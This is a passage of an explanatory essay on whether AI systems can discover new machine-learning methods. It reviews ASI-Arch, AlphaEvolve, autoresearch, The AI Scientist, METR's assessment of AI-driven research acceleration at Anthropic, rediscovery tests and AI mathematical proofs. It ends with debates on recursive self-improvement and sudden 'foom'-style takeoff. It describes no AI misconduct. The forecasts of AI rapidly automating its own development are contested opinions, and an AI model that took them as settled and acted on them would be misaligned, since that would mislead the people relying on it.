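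Xu and colleagues emphasise that the number of record-setting designs grew almost in proportion to the number of experiments. That would also happen if the program learned nothing and every candidate had a 6 percent chance of success, since 1,773 candidates would then yield about 106 successes, spread evenly over the run. Three-quarters of the candidates beat DeltaNet at the smallest size, so good candidates were evidently common in this search, as they were in the spaces where random choice had done well. A comparison with OpenEvolve, an open-source program modelled on AlphaEvolve, does suggest that ASI-Arch's design helped. With the same language model and 120 attempts each, ASI-Arch produced a valid design in 37 percent of its attempts and OpenEvolve in 8 percent.

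The winning networks send information along several paths and use gates to decide how much each path contributes. Many networks set these shares with softmax, so a path that gets 0.9 leaves only 0.1 for the rest. The best ASI-Arch design gives every path its own gate, so one can get 0.9 and another 0.8. Gates of this kind go back to the LSTM, but the particular combination was new. Rules that the system drew from its results also improved three other kinds of linear-time network, by 0.14 to 2.05 points.

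A language model sorted the ideas in each design by origin. It traced 52 percent to the human literature, 38 percent to the system's own earlier experiments and 10 percent to neither, which Xu and colleagues call originality. Among the 105 best designs, the original share fell to 7 percent and the share from experiments rose to 45 percent. The best designs therefore drew more on the system's own results, which is engineering iteration. However, the labels are a model's judgement, and training a small network briefly may be a poor test of an unusual idea.

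People chose linear attention as the problem, DeltaNet as the baseline, and the papers used for the notes. People may no longer need to choose the papers, since notes compiled by GPT-5.5 worked about as well in a shorter run. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports the same 1,773 rounds and 105 designs, and extends the method to training data and training algorithms.

### A learning rule that a network discovered

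Some new methods come from sources other than language models. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind used gradient descent to discover a rule for reinforcement learning. People normally write such rules. In a common one, an agent predicts how much reward it will get, then moves each prediction towards the sum of the reward it receives and its next prediction. If an agent playing a game predicts 5 more points, then receives 1 and predicts another 6, the rule raises the earlier prediction from 5 towards 7.

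Oh and colleagues replaced the written rule with a neural network. This network receives a record of what an agent did and what happened, and outputs targets for the agent's predictions and choices. Many agents used the network to learn to play 57 Atari games. Gradient descent then adjusted the network so that the agents it trained would earn more reward. The agents also made extra predictions with no preassigned meaning, so the network could determine what they should represent.

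The search took about three days on roughly a thousand processor cores. The rule it produced outperformed the leading human-designed rules on the Atari games and also worked well on games not used in the search. The researchers found that some of the extra predictions anticipated important events such as large rewards.

This comes closer to a new kind of component than ASI-Arch did, because people did not choose what the agents should predict. They did decide that the agents should make predictions, and they chose the games and the use of gradient descent to improve the rule. Nobody had argued for the rule before it was tested, and it consists of weights that nobody can read as a formula. All the evidence comes from games and similar simulated worlds, and the rule has not become a standard way to train language models.

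### AlphaEvolve in Google's data centres

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, has the clearest record of practical use. Engineers supply an evaluator and mark which parts of a program AlphaEvolve may change, and Google's Gemini models write the changes. One result was a short formula for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. It recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing resources, which would otherwise sit idle.

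AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide up the large matrix multiplications used in training Gemini. This made the multiplications 23 percent faster and so shortened the whole training run by 1 percent. AlphaEvolve took days to do work that had previously taken engineers months. The training run still performs the same calculation, so this speedup, like FlashAttention's, doesn't count toward a compute-equivalent gain measured in operations.

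People had already identified both problems and knew how to measure success. A 1 percent saving is valuable to a company that spends as much on training as Google does, and it helped train the models that AlphaEvolve runs on. But it is a very small step compared with the changes this history covers.

### Experiments that last five minutes

In March 2026 Karpathy released autoresearch, a version of the loop that runs on one GPU. As Jain, Yadav and Kotian (2026) explain in *AutoResearch-RL*, an agent edits a single training file, trains a small language model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the model predicts unseen text better. Otherwise it restores the old file. It can run about 100 trials in eight hours.

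Karpathy let an agent work on nanochat for about two days. It tried roughly 700 changes and kept about 20. When he applied these to a larger model, together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11 percent. Several corrected oversights in settings he had tuned by hand. This is a real achievement for the agent, since Karpathy had years of experience with such models, but it is the kind one expects from patient iteration.

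The 2026 successors vary in quality. Jain and colleagues report better results after training the agent further, but their results are not usable evidence. The agent they name is a closed Claude model whose weights outsiders can't adjust, and the paper lists "Claude AI" of "Deepmind" as an author.

Ning and colleagues provide much better evidence on how the agents made improvements. They ran 1,197 trials across three tasks, and people did not choose or repair any trial after the start. The trials produced combinations of known techniques.

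| Task | Starting recipe | Best result | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compress a language model into 16 megabytes (lower is better) | 1.0810 | 1.0722 | 900 |
| Train a small chatbot in a fixed time (higher is better) | 0.1618 | 0.2244 | 200 |
| Reach 96 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 (seconds) | 26.36 | 25.15 | 97 |

The second gain is by far the largest. In one sequence of trials, an agent found that the attention code used a slow method and replaced it with a faster one. Other agents then used the time saved to train on more text. The starting recipe evidently left much room for improvement, whereas the first task started from the best entry on a public ranking and the result improved by less than 1 percent.

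On that first task, Ning and colleagues also ran the agents without the record of earlier trials. In 200 trials, agents without the record improved the score by 0.33 percent, and agents with it by 0.73 percent. This suggests that the agents used earlier results, as an engineer would, rather than simply sampling plausible edits. Even so, only 45 of the 1,197 trials set a new best score. Another 592 ran properly without improving anything, and the rest crashed or broke a rule.

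Later searches use far more capable models and fewer trials. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* used 16 agents, all running GPT-6 Astra, for a total of 80 rounds. The search tested designs with about 150 million parameters and scaled the best one to 1.3 billion, the same final size as in ASI-Arch.

"Algorithm discovery" sometimes refers to useful engineering with existing algorithms rather than the discovery of a new way to learn. Du, Yan and colleagues (2026) use the phrase for MLEvolve, a system that won medals in 65.3 percent of the data-science competitions in a benchmark called MLE-Bench. MLEvolve starts with a list of known models suited to each type of task, then works out how to prepare the data and how to train and combine the models.

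### The AI Scientist

Most of these systems stop when they have a score, but The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI and academic collaborators described in *Nature* in 2026, also writes a paper. It proposes an idea, looks for earlier work, writes and runs the experiments, draws the graphs and drafts the text. An early version did this for about $15 a paper.

In 2025 the team submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, with the organisers' agreement. The reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI, but not which ones. They scored one of the three highly enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. That paper proposed a penalty meant to help networks combine familiar pieces in new ways, and reported that it didn't help. The organisers had asked for negative results, so this was a proper contribution.

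The system had a reason for its idea before the test, so the idea could count as a small insight by the definition used here, even though it failed. But people chose the workshop and picked the three papers from a larger batch, and the team judged that none of the three met the main conference's standard. Acceptance at a workshop is also a weak sign that an idea matters, because a paper can be sound without anyone using it.

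### How the systems arrived at their results

The questions asked of human inventors apply here too, and the systems' logs often answer them better than human papers do.

| System | Candidates | Source of the candidates | Reason given before the test? | Who recognised the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's learning rule | One network, adjusted continually | Gradient descent | No | The researchers |
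| AlphaEvolve | Many programs for each problem | Edits to high-scoring programs | Not required | Google's engineers |
| ASI-Arch | 1,773 | Earlier results and notes on papers | Yes, by a language model | The researchers, after larger tests |
| Autoresearch | About 700 | Mostly reactions to earlier results | Briefly, by the agent | Karpathy |
| Ning and colleagues' agents | 1,197 | Mostly reactions to earlier results | Yes, a hypothesis for each trial | The evaluator, then the researchers |
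| The AI Scientist | Three submitted, from a larger batch | Ideas checked against the literature | Yes | Workshop reviewers |

The fourth column should be interpreted cautiously, because a language model can write a plausible reason for any change, and these systems wrote one for every failure as well as every success. A reason that a human inventor states in advance is informative partly because people rarely develop hundreds of ideas. For an agent, better evidence would be a prediction that could easily have been wrong, such as how much a change will help and on which examples. Nobody in these projects reports a systematic test of such predictions.

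The results also differ in how much they change the field. A better component does an existing job more efficiently, a new component does something no existing component did, and a new paradigm changes how most of the field works.

| Kind of result | Reached in public work? | Examples and largest test | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better component | Yes | AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication, in full-scale Gemini training; Karpathy's settings, in small models | Google and nanochat |
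| New component | Arguably | DeepMind's learning rule, in games; ASI-Arch's gated paths, at 1.3 billion parameters | No leading language model is known to use either |
| New paradigm | No | None | None |

ASI-Arch's largest runs each took about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 2,700 times fewer than GPT-3's training. The lack of adoption is not surprising, since many modifications to the transformer stopped helping when other people tested them in larger models.

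### Inside Anthropic

One defence of AI discovery is that these systems are young and that companies keep their best results private. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was able to examine part of this argument at Anthropic. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after 11 weeks with the company's data. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the evaluators had test scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and about 15 interviews with staff.

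METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. The main public evidence is an index of many benchmarks, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

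A faster pace doesn't by itself show that AI was responsible. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez explains that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but that METR did not think these could explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that about 80 percent of the current speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI.

Staff gave much higher figures for their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average. This figure may be exaggerated, but it is compatible with a doubling of overall progress. If a project spends half its time waiting for training runs, doing the other half 12 times as fast makes the whole project only 1.85 times as fast.

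Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates from this that coding agents alone more than doubled what a researcher gets done. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

Anthropic told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting people, with few fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that those would soon matter more. People may be having the same ideas as before and testing them sooner. Agents may also be contributing hundreds of small improvements, like those from autoresearch, or suggesting some of the important ideas in conversation. The index can't be used to tell which of these is happening, because it measures how well the finished models do on well-specified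 tasks.

The evidence that might distinguish them is secret, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

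The companies' other statements are consistent with that. In a timeline of its own work, Anthropic says today's agents run code and delegate hours of work to other agents, and it places agents that build and train models themselves at an unspecified future date. It attributed an earlier jump in capability with its Mythos model to human research. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. In these statements, neither company names a training method that an AI originated. But the situation seems to be changing quickly. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration by AI, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that it already has.

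So the defence has some force. A company that found a much better architecture by machine would have good reason to hide it. McCandlish's explanation is what one would expect to hear in that case, but also if the secret were a long list of small improvements. The public systems are also weak evidence about the best current models, because ASI-Arch mostly ran on o3 and GPT-4.1, which GPT-6 Astra has far surpassed.

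There may also have been too little time for anyone to recognise a major discovery. Attention replaced recurrence only after three years and another group's work, and diffusion models took five years to produce good pictures. ASI-Arch's 105 designs are public, and one of them may look important later, as Linnainmaa's thesis did, though nothing in their test scores suggests this.

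## Whether AI could find the next shift

When an AI system fails on an open problem, it is hard to know whether the system was weak or the problem had no good solution. A rediscovery test avoids this by hiding a known discovery from a model and checking whether the model can find it again.

### Twenty hidden algorithms

In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) hid 20 textbook algorithms from a language model, one at a time. They used unlearning, which is further training that suppresses one piece of knowledge, because training a new model on text that never mentions the algorithm would have cost too much. During unlearning, they asked the model questions about the algorithm, and a second model judged the answers. An answer earned a reward only if it was readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm.

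They then set programming tasks with time limits that only an efficient algorithm could meet. Each model could run its code, and when a submission failed, a copy of the model suggested what had gone wrong. Each model had 128 attempts at every algorithm with no hint, 128 with a general hint and 128 with a step-by-step explanation in words.

The table gives success rates for Gemma-4-12B, the largest of the three models.

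| Algorithm | Purpose | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huffman | Give common symbols shorter codes | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Dijkstra | Find the shortest routes in a network | 88.3% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Moore vote | Find the item that fills more than half of a list | 0% | 3.1% | 87.5% |
| Knuth–Morris–Pratt | Find a phrase in a long text | 0% | 3.1% | 85.9% |
| Strassen | Multiply matrices | 0% | 0% | 88.3% |
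| Hungarian | Assign workers to jobs at the lowest cost | 0% | 0% | 17.2% |
| Average of all 20 | | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

Without hints, the three models between them recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms. With step-by-step hints, two models recovered all 20 and the third recovered 16. So in most cases, the models could write the program once they had been given the idea.

The Moore vote, which finds the majority item in a list of votes, shows the difference. The program goes through the list once, keeping a candidate and a count. A vote for the candidate adds one to the count, and any other vote subtracts one. When the count is zero, the next vote becomes the new candidate. For the votes A, B, A, C, A, the count goes 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, and the program ends with A. This works because each vote against a majority item can cancel only one vote for it, so some are always left over. The method takes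 a few lines of code, but none of the models produced it unaided.

A model that fails 128 times in a row might still succeed with more attempts. With a 2 percent chance of success on each attempt, it would fail that many times in a row about one time in 13, so a search with thousands of attempts might find some of the missing algorithms. Feedback from a stronger model raised one model's average success rate from 20.5 to 36.6 percent but didn't help it find any of the missing algorithms. It recovered half of the algorithms with or without the feedback.

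Zhao and colleagues treat their results as a rough upper limit on what these models could invent, because some knowledge probably survives unlearning. The results could also be too low, because unlearning damaged Gemma's general reasoning. Its average score on a mathematics competition fell from 82 to 68 percent. But one of the smaller models lost only about 4 points and still missed the same nine algorithms, plus one more.

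A bigger limitation is that the models had only 4 to 12 billion parameters, far below the best models of 2026. The group tested models of 27 and 31 billion parameters only in a weaker experiment, which prevented a model from writing an algorithm's name but left its knowledge intact. Blocking the names lowered the average success rate across four models by 23 points. The models evidently rely on names to recall methods, though they still found 92.5 percent of the algorithms at least once.

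### Training only on old text

Researchers have also hidden discoveries from models by training them only on text from before 1900 or before 1931. Later discoveries should then be missing from the training data, so no unlearning is needed.

Modern knowledge can leak into a model meant to learn only from old text. A scan of an old book may include a modern introduction, and library catalogues contain wrong dates. If researchers use a modern model to teach the old one to answer questions, it may pass on modern ideas too. Old text is also scarce. If an archive holds 100 billion usable tokens, the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter suggests a model with 5 billion parameters, a fourteenth of Chinchilla's size. A success might therefore be due to a leak, and a model that fails might just be too small.

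The tester also chooses the question. Someone who asks a pre-1900 model why the measured speed of light doesn't depend on the Earth's motion has already picked an anomaly that led to a breakthrough, out of many that didn't. The programming tasks also revealed that an efficient algorithm existed, whereas Bahdanau had no guarantee that a better translator was possible. To follow the history of machine learning more closely, testers would train a model on text from before 2014, which is plentiful, then give it a recurrent translator to experiment with, without mentioning long sentences.

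### The proofs of October 2026

One algorithm the small models missed was Strassen's, which multiplies two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of the usual eight. When it is applied repeatedly to large matrices, doubling their size multiplies the work by 7 instead of 8. The best method known before October 2026 had a factor of about 5.2. On October 6 OpenAI released a method, found by an unreleased model, with a factor of about 4.8. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that it uses a completely different approach from the earlier record. So the small models' failure to find Strassen's algorithm is a poor guide to what the best models can do.

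The release solved 372 open problems, including Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, getting even slightly closer to the best answer than the standard methods do is as hard as solving the hardest problems in a class called NP. Proofs in this area often depend on a code that turns a short answer into a much longer string, so that a checker can catch a wrong answer by looking at a few symbols.

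The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. Her husband, Aaronson, quotes her as saying that the AI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". The proof used neither the existing "long code" nor the existing "short code". She also found the paper horribly written, and thought a more natural proof might still exist.

A code is a way of representing a problem, so a new code meets half of the definition of insight used here. The other half, a reason stated before the test, is harder to check because a finished proof is both the reason and the test, and it seldom includes failed attempts. The model may have reached the code by reasoning, or by trying and discarding many others.

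Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and that each solution took an average of three hours' worth of computation. OpenAI searched over problems, trying thousands and publishing the ones that worked, but it ran far fewer experiments on any one problem than the 1,773 that ASI-Arch ran and scored. The new code therefore probably came from insight rather than blind search, though a record of the failed attempts could change that judgement.

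Fortnow (2026) notes in *Open No More* that the model solved fewer than 10 percent of the problems it received, and that none of the results brings anyone closer to settling whether P equals NP. People also chose the problems. Khot's conjecture was itself an insight, because it gave a whole field a new question to work on. Zvi adds that nobody can yet show that AI is better than people at making conjectures.

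People were also making progress on this problem. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof in September. This fits Merton's view of discovery, although one of the results came from AI.

### New combinations of known tools

Other AI proofs of 2026 depended more on connecting existing theories. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs in a set of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. It used algebraic number theory, which had been standard for decades but which mathematicians had thought a far-fetched approach to this problem.

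In The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom explains why people had missed the proof. Somebody had to spend serious time on the problem, bet that Erdős was wrong, want to restate his construction in terms of number fields, and know a specialised theory about those fields. Few people would have met all four conditions. Bloom credited the AI with superhuman patience and very broad knowledge of technical methods.

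The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* is more sceptical, arguing that OpenAI had probably tried many of Erdős's problems until one worked, and that a mathematician later reproduced the result with a publicly available model. The success may therefore owe more to search or better prompting than to a cleverer model. That is a fair objection to the idea that the new model was a big step up, but the mathematician already knew which problem to pick.

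The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November seems to be another combination of known tools, on a huge scale. The mathematician Levent Alpöge and an unreleased Claude model produced it over six weeks. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Terence Tao, quoted in Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #221*, said it appears to draw on the full power of modern work in two large areas of number theory.

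Combining old parts might be enough to change machine learning too. The transformer's designers built it largely from existing parts after seeing that they could leave out recurrence. An AI that could draw on a wide range of literature and keep trying combinations might do something similar, especially with methods from fields that few machine learning researchers follow.

### Research without a proof checker

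Mathematics has an unusually good evaluator in the proof checker Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Chance doesn't affect the result, and a long proof that passes is worth having even if nobody understands it yet. People still have to check that the formal statement is the one they meant. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen compared OpenAI's Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes problem with the accompanying paper and found that they didn't match. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

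The gap between the formal test and the real goal is much wider in machine learning than in mathematics. A network can have a low loss and still reason badly, as the experiment that replaced softmax showed. Each test also takes time on expensive chips, whereas mathematicians can often rule out an idea by thinking.

Some machine learning problems have a clear evaluator. For example, an AI could work today on finding a network that translates better than an LSTM with the same compute. But ImageNet and the idea of treating every language task as text to complete changed what researchers tried to measure, and there is no equivalent of a proof checker for judging that kind of change.

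AI has become very good at some kinds of problem without becoming equally good at others. In *Grant Sanderson*, Patel recalls asking Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, whether an AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad could do anything a person can. Sanderson expected it to be one more benchmark, and Patel now thinks he was right. "The missing quadrant in responses to AI", a November 2026 essay by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, similarly describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

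Results in machine learning are harder to check than mathematical proofs and easier to check than claims in a field like history. A training run gives a definite number within minutes or days, much faster than experiments in most sciences, but that number may not measure what matters.

### The argument for automation

The argument that AI will soon find the next shift has three premises:

- Past shifts came largely from guided trial, in which people tried something, looked at the result and tried again.
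- AI systems can run many more trials than people can.
- A developer can recognise a shift from tests that are cheap enough to run many times.

The history only partly supports the claim about guided trial. Krizhevsky spent a year tuning and Parmar tried many versions of the transformer, but both were developing ideas that someone already had. Bahdanau arrived at attention after very few attempts. More trials would have made these ideas work sooner, but might not have produced them.

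The proofs of 2026 make this less of an obstacle, because they suggest that AI can also come up with some of the ideas. But an argument based on these proofs depends on insight carrying over from mathematics to machine learning, where results are harder to evaluate reliably, rather than on past shifts having come mostly from trial and error.

### What the trials cost

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the computation behind 36 innovations used in the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 by adding up the training runs in the paper that introduced each one. The transformer's published experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 1/7,500 as many as training GPT-3. Each of ASI-Arch's largest runs used three times as many operations as all of those experiments combined.

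About half the innovations would have been possible with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, or with no more hardware than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed hardly any operations, because they were faster ways to calculate the same result. Some of these still needed many chips. Testing ZeRO, a method of dividing a model's memory among chips, took hardware about as powerful as 50 H100s.

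An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A company running 10,000 of them at 40 percent of that speed could repeat all the published transformer experiments more than 8,000 times a day. By that measure, the claim that AI can run many more trials looks very strong.

However, the computation needed to develop a typical innovation has grown about 2.5-fold a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding innovations that needed hardly any. If this growth continues until 2028, a typical innovation will require about 10²⁴ operations, and the same 10,000 chips would need about three days to run the experiments behind it.

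Barnett's figures measure the computation that researchers used, which may be more than they needed. People with plenty of chips have little reason to use them sparingly, and they might get by with smaller experiments if they had to. The estimates also leave out failed experiments that never reached a paper, such as most of Parmar's, and the larger tests that other groups ran later to see whether an idea still worked at scale. The innovations all concern pretraining and come from models that succeeded.

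AI agents can write code and suggest changes much faster than people can, but this doesn't give them more chips to run experiments on. If agents run 100 times as many experiments with the same total compute, the average experiment can use only a hundredth as much. They could make up for some of this by choosing better experiments or stopping bad ones early. Beyond that, whether they could find the next shift this way depends heavily on how much they can learn from small experiments.

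### Recognising a shift in a small test

The transformer would have been fairly easy to recognise, because it clearly beat the LSTM even in the tiny models of Gundlach and colleagues. Chain-of-thought prompting would have failed a test on small models, because it did little for them.

A search run at small scale could miss a method that is better at large scale. Suppose a new method's loss starts higher than the old method's but falls faster with compute. Suppose also that at 10¹⁸ operations the new method needs ten times as much compute as the old one to reach the same loss, and that each thousandfold increase in the budget cuts that ratio by a factor of ten. A search that keeps the best scores at 10¹⁸ operations will discard the new method, although the two are equal at 10²¹ and the new one needs only a tenth as much compute at 10²⁴.

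A more careful search could compare slopes instead of scores. In this example, the new method is about 46 times worse at 10¹⁶ operations, 22 times worse at 10¹⁷ and 10 times worse at 10¹⁸. These three small runs would be enough to show that the gap is closing, and together they would take little more compute than the largest alone. An automated search could therefore use scaling laws to guard against this problem.

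The defence depends on measuring the slope correctly, which is difficult in small models, as the mistake in Kaplan's scaling rule showed. An automated search over thousands of methods would also find many slopes that look steep by chance, so it would have to test the promising methods at larger sizes, where tests use the most compute.

Other sciences offer more extreme cases. Patel points out in the introduction to an interview with Tao, *Terence Tao*, that a correct idea can take decades or even millennia to verify, and that the better theory may make worse predictions in the meantime. Copernicus put the sun at the centre but kept circular orbits, and his model was less accurate than Ptolemy's, which had the Earth at the centre. A search program that scored the two models on how well they predicted the planets' positions would have kept Ptolemy's.

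Backing ideas that have beautiful reasons behind them isn't reliable either. In the same interview, Tao tells how Johannes Kepler noticed that the six known planets had five gaps between their orbits, and that there are exactly five regular solids, such as the cube. Kepler thought the solids fitted between the orbits and found this beautiful. He was wrong, and he found his laws of planetary motion only after working through detailed observations.

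Researchers usually find out whether a new idea works sooner in machine learning than they did in astronomy, within a few years for attention and diffusion models. Faster experiments could shorten these delays, because researchers spent much of that time improving other components. But running more trials on the computers of 1971 would not have helped much with backpropagation.

### Few insights or many improvements

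The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued about a closely related question on a shared blog in 2008. They debated it again in person in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street, which planned a sequel with new speakers for October 2026, according to a sponsor's note for Patel's interview *Noam Brown* (2026).

Yudkowsky thought that a small number of deep insights might separate weak AI from very powerful AI. A single project that found them could pull far ahead of the others, especially if its AI began improving itself. He pointed out that human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzee brains and have much the same design, but people can do vastly more. Hanson thought that intelligence depends on many useful tools and pieces of knowledge. Improvements would then come from many places and spread between projects, as they do in the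 rest of the economy, so no one project would get very far ahead.

Yudkowsky and Hanson can each find support in the efficiency experiments. Yudkowsky can point to the step from LSTMs to transformers, which accounts for most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured. Hanson can point to the gains from better training data, which came from a long series of small changes by many teams.

But the number of insights doesn't determine how sudden progress will be. The transformer was one large step, but its benefits arrived gradually. Because Google published it, other companies could use it immediately. Many small improvements could add up to very fast progress if thousands of AI agents were making them at the same time.

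Byrnes's 2025 essay "Foom & Doom" gives a reason to expect a sudden change from a new paradigm. He argues that today's language models will not lead to superintelligence, and that a different method, closer to how the brain learns, eventually will. In his view, language models became useful early because they imitate what people write. A system that learned without imitation would have to work things out for itself before it was useful, and by then it would be close to superintelligence. Byrnes guesses that the research remaining at that point might take between zero and 30 person-years.

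The past shifts don't look like this, since early versions of AlexNet and the transformer only matched their rivals and needed more work to beat them. Byrnes could reply that this work would happen while the new method still looked unimportant, so outsiders wouldn't notice it. The reply is consistent, but it makes the theory hard to test in advance, since a long quiet period would be expected whether or not the theory is right.

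### Forecasts

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel writes that earlier that year he thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind after watching AI's progress in verifiable fields and thinking about what it implied for AI research. The inference from mathematics to machine learning is uncertain because results in machine learning are noisier to evaluate. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he grants that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive.

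At the end of that month, Patel hosted a debate between the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. According to his summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), they differed mainly on the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent and Erdil at around 20 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They agreed that the difference matters less than it seems, because even a 20 percent chance calls for a serious plan.

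Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. They don't assume it will end in superintelligence, and they think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. The history of machine learning partly supports this view, since researchers often took years to adopt a method that already worked. It supports the view less in the case of a company whose own agents do most of the research, because agents have no careers invested in the old method.

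None of these forecasts is about whether AI will find a new paradigm. AI research could speed up a great deal through better data, faster code and larger training runs while everyone kept using transformers. AI could also find a successor to the transformer whose benefits take years to appear. A person could therefore reasonably give AI a higher or lower chance of making a discovery like attention than Erdil's 20 percent or Kokotajlo's 50 percent.
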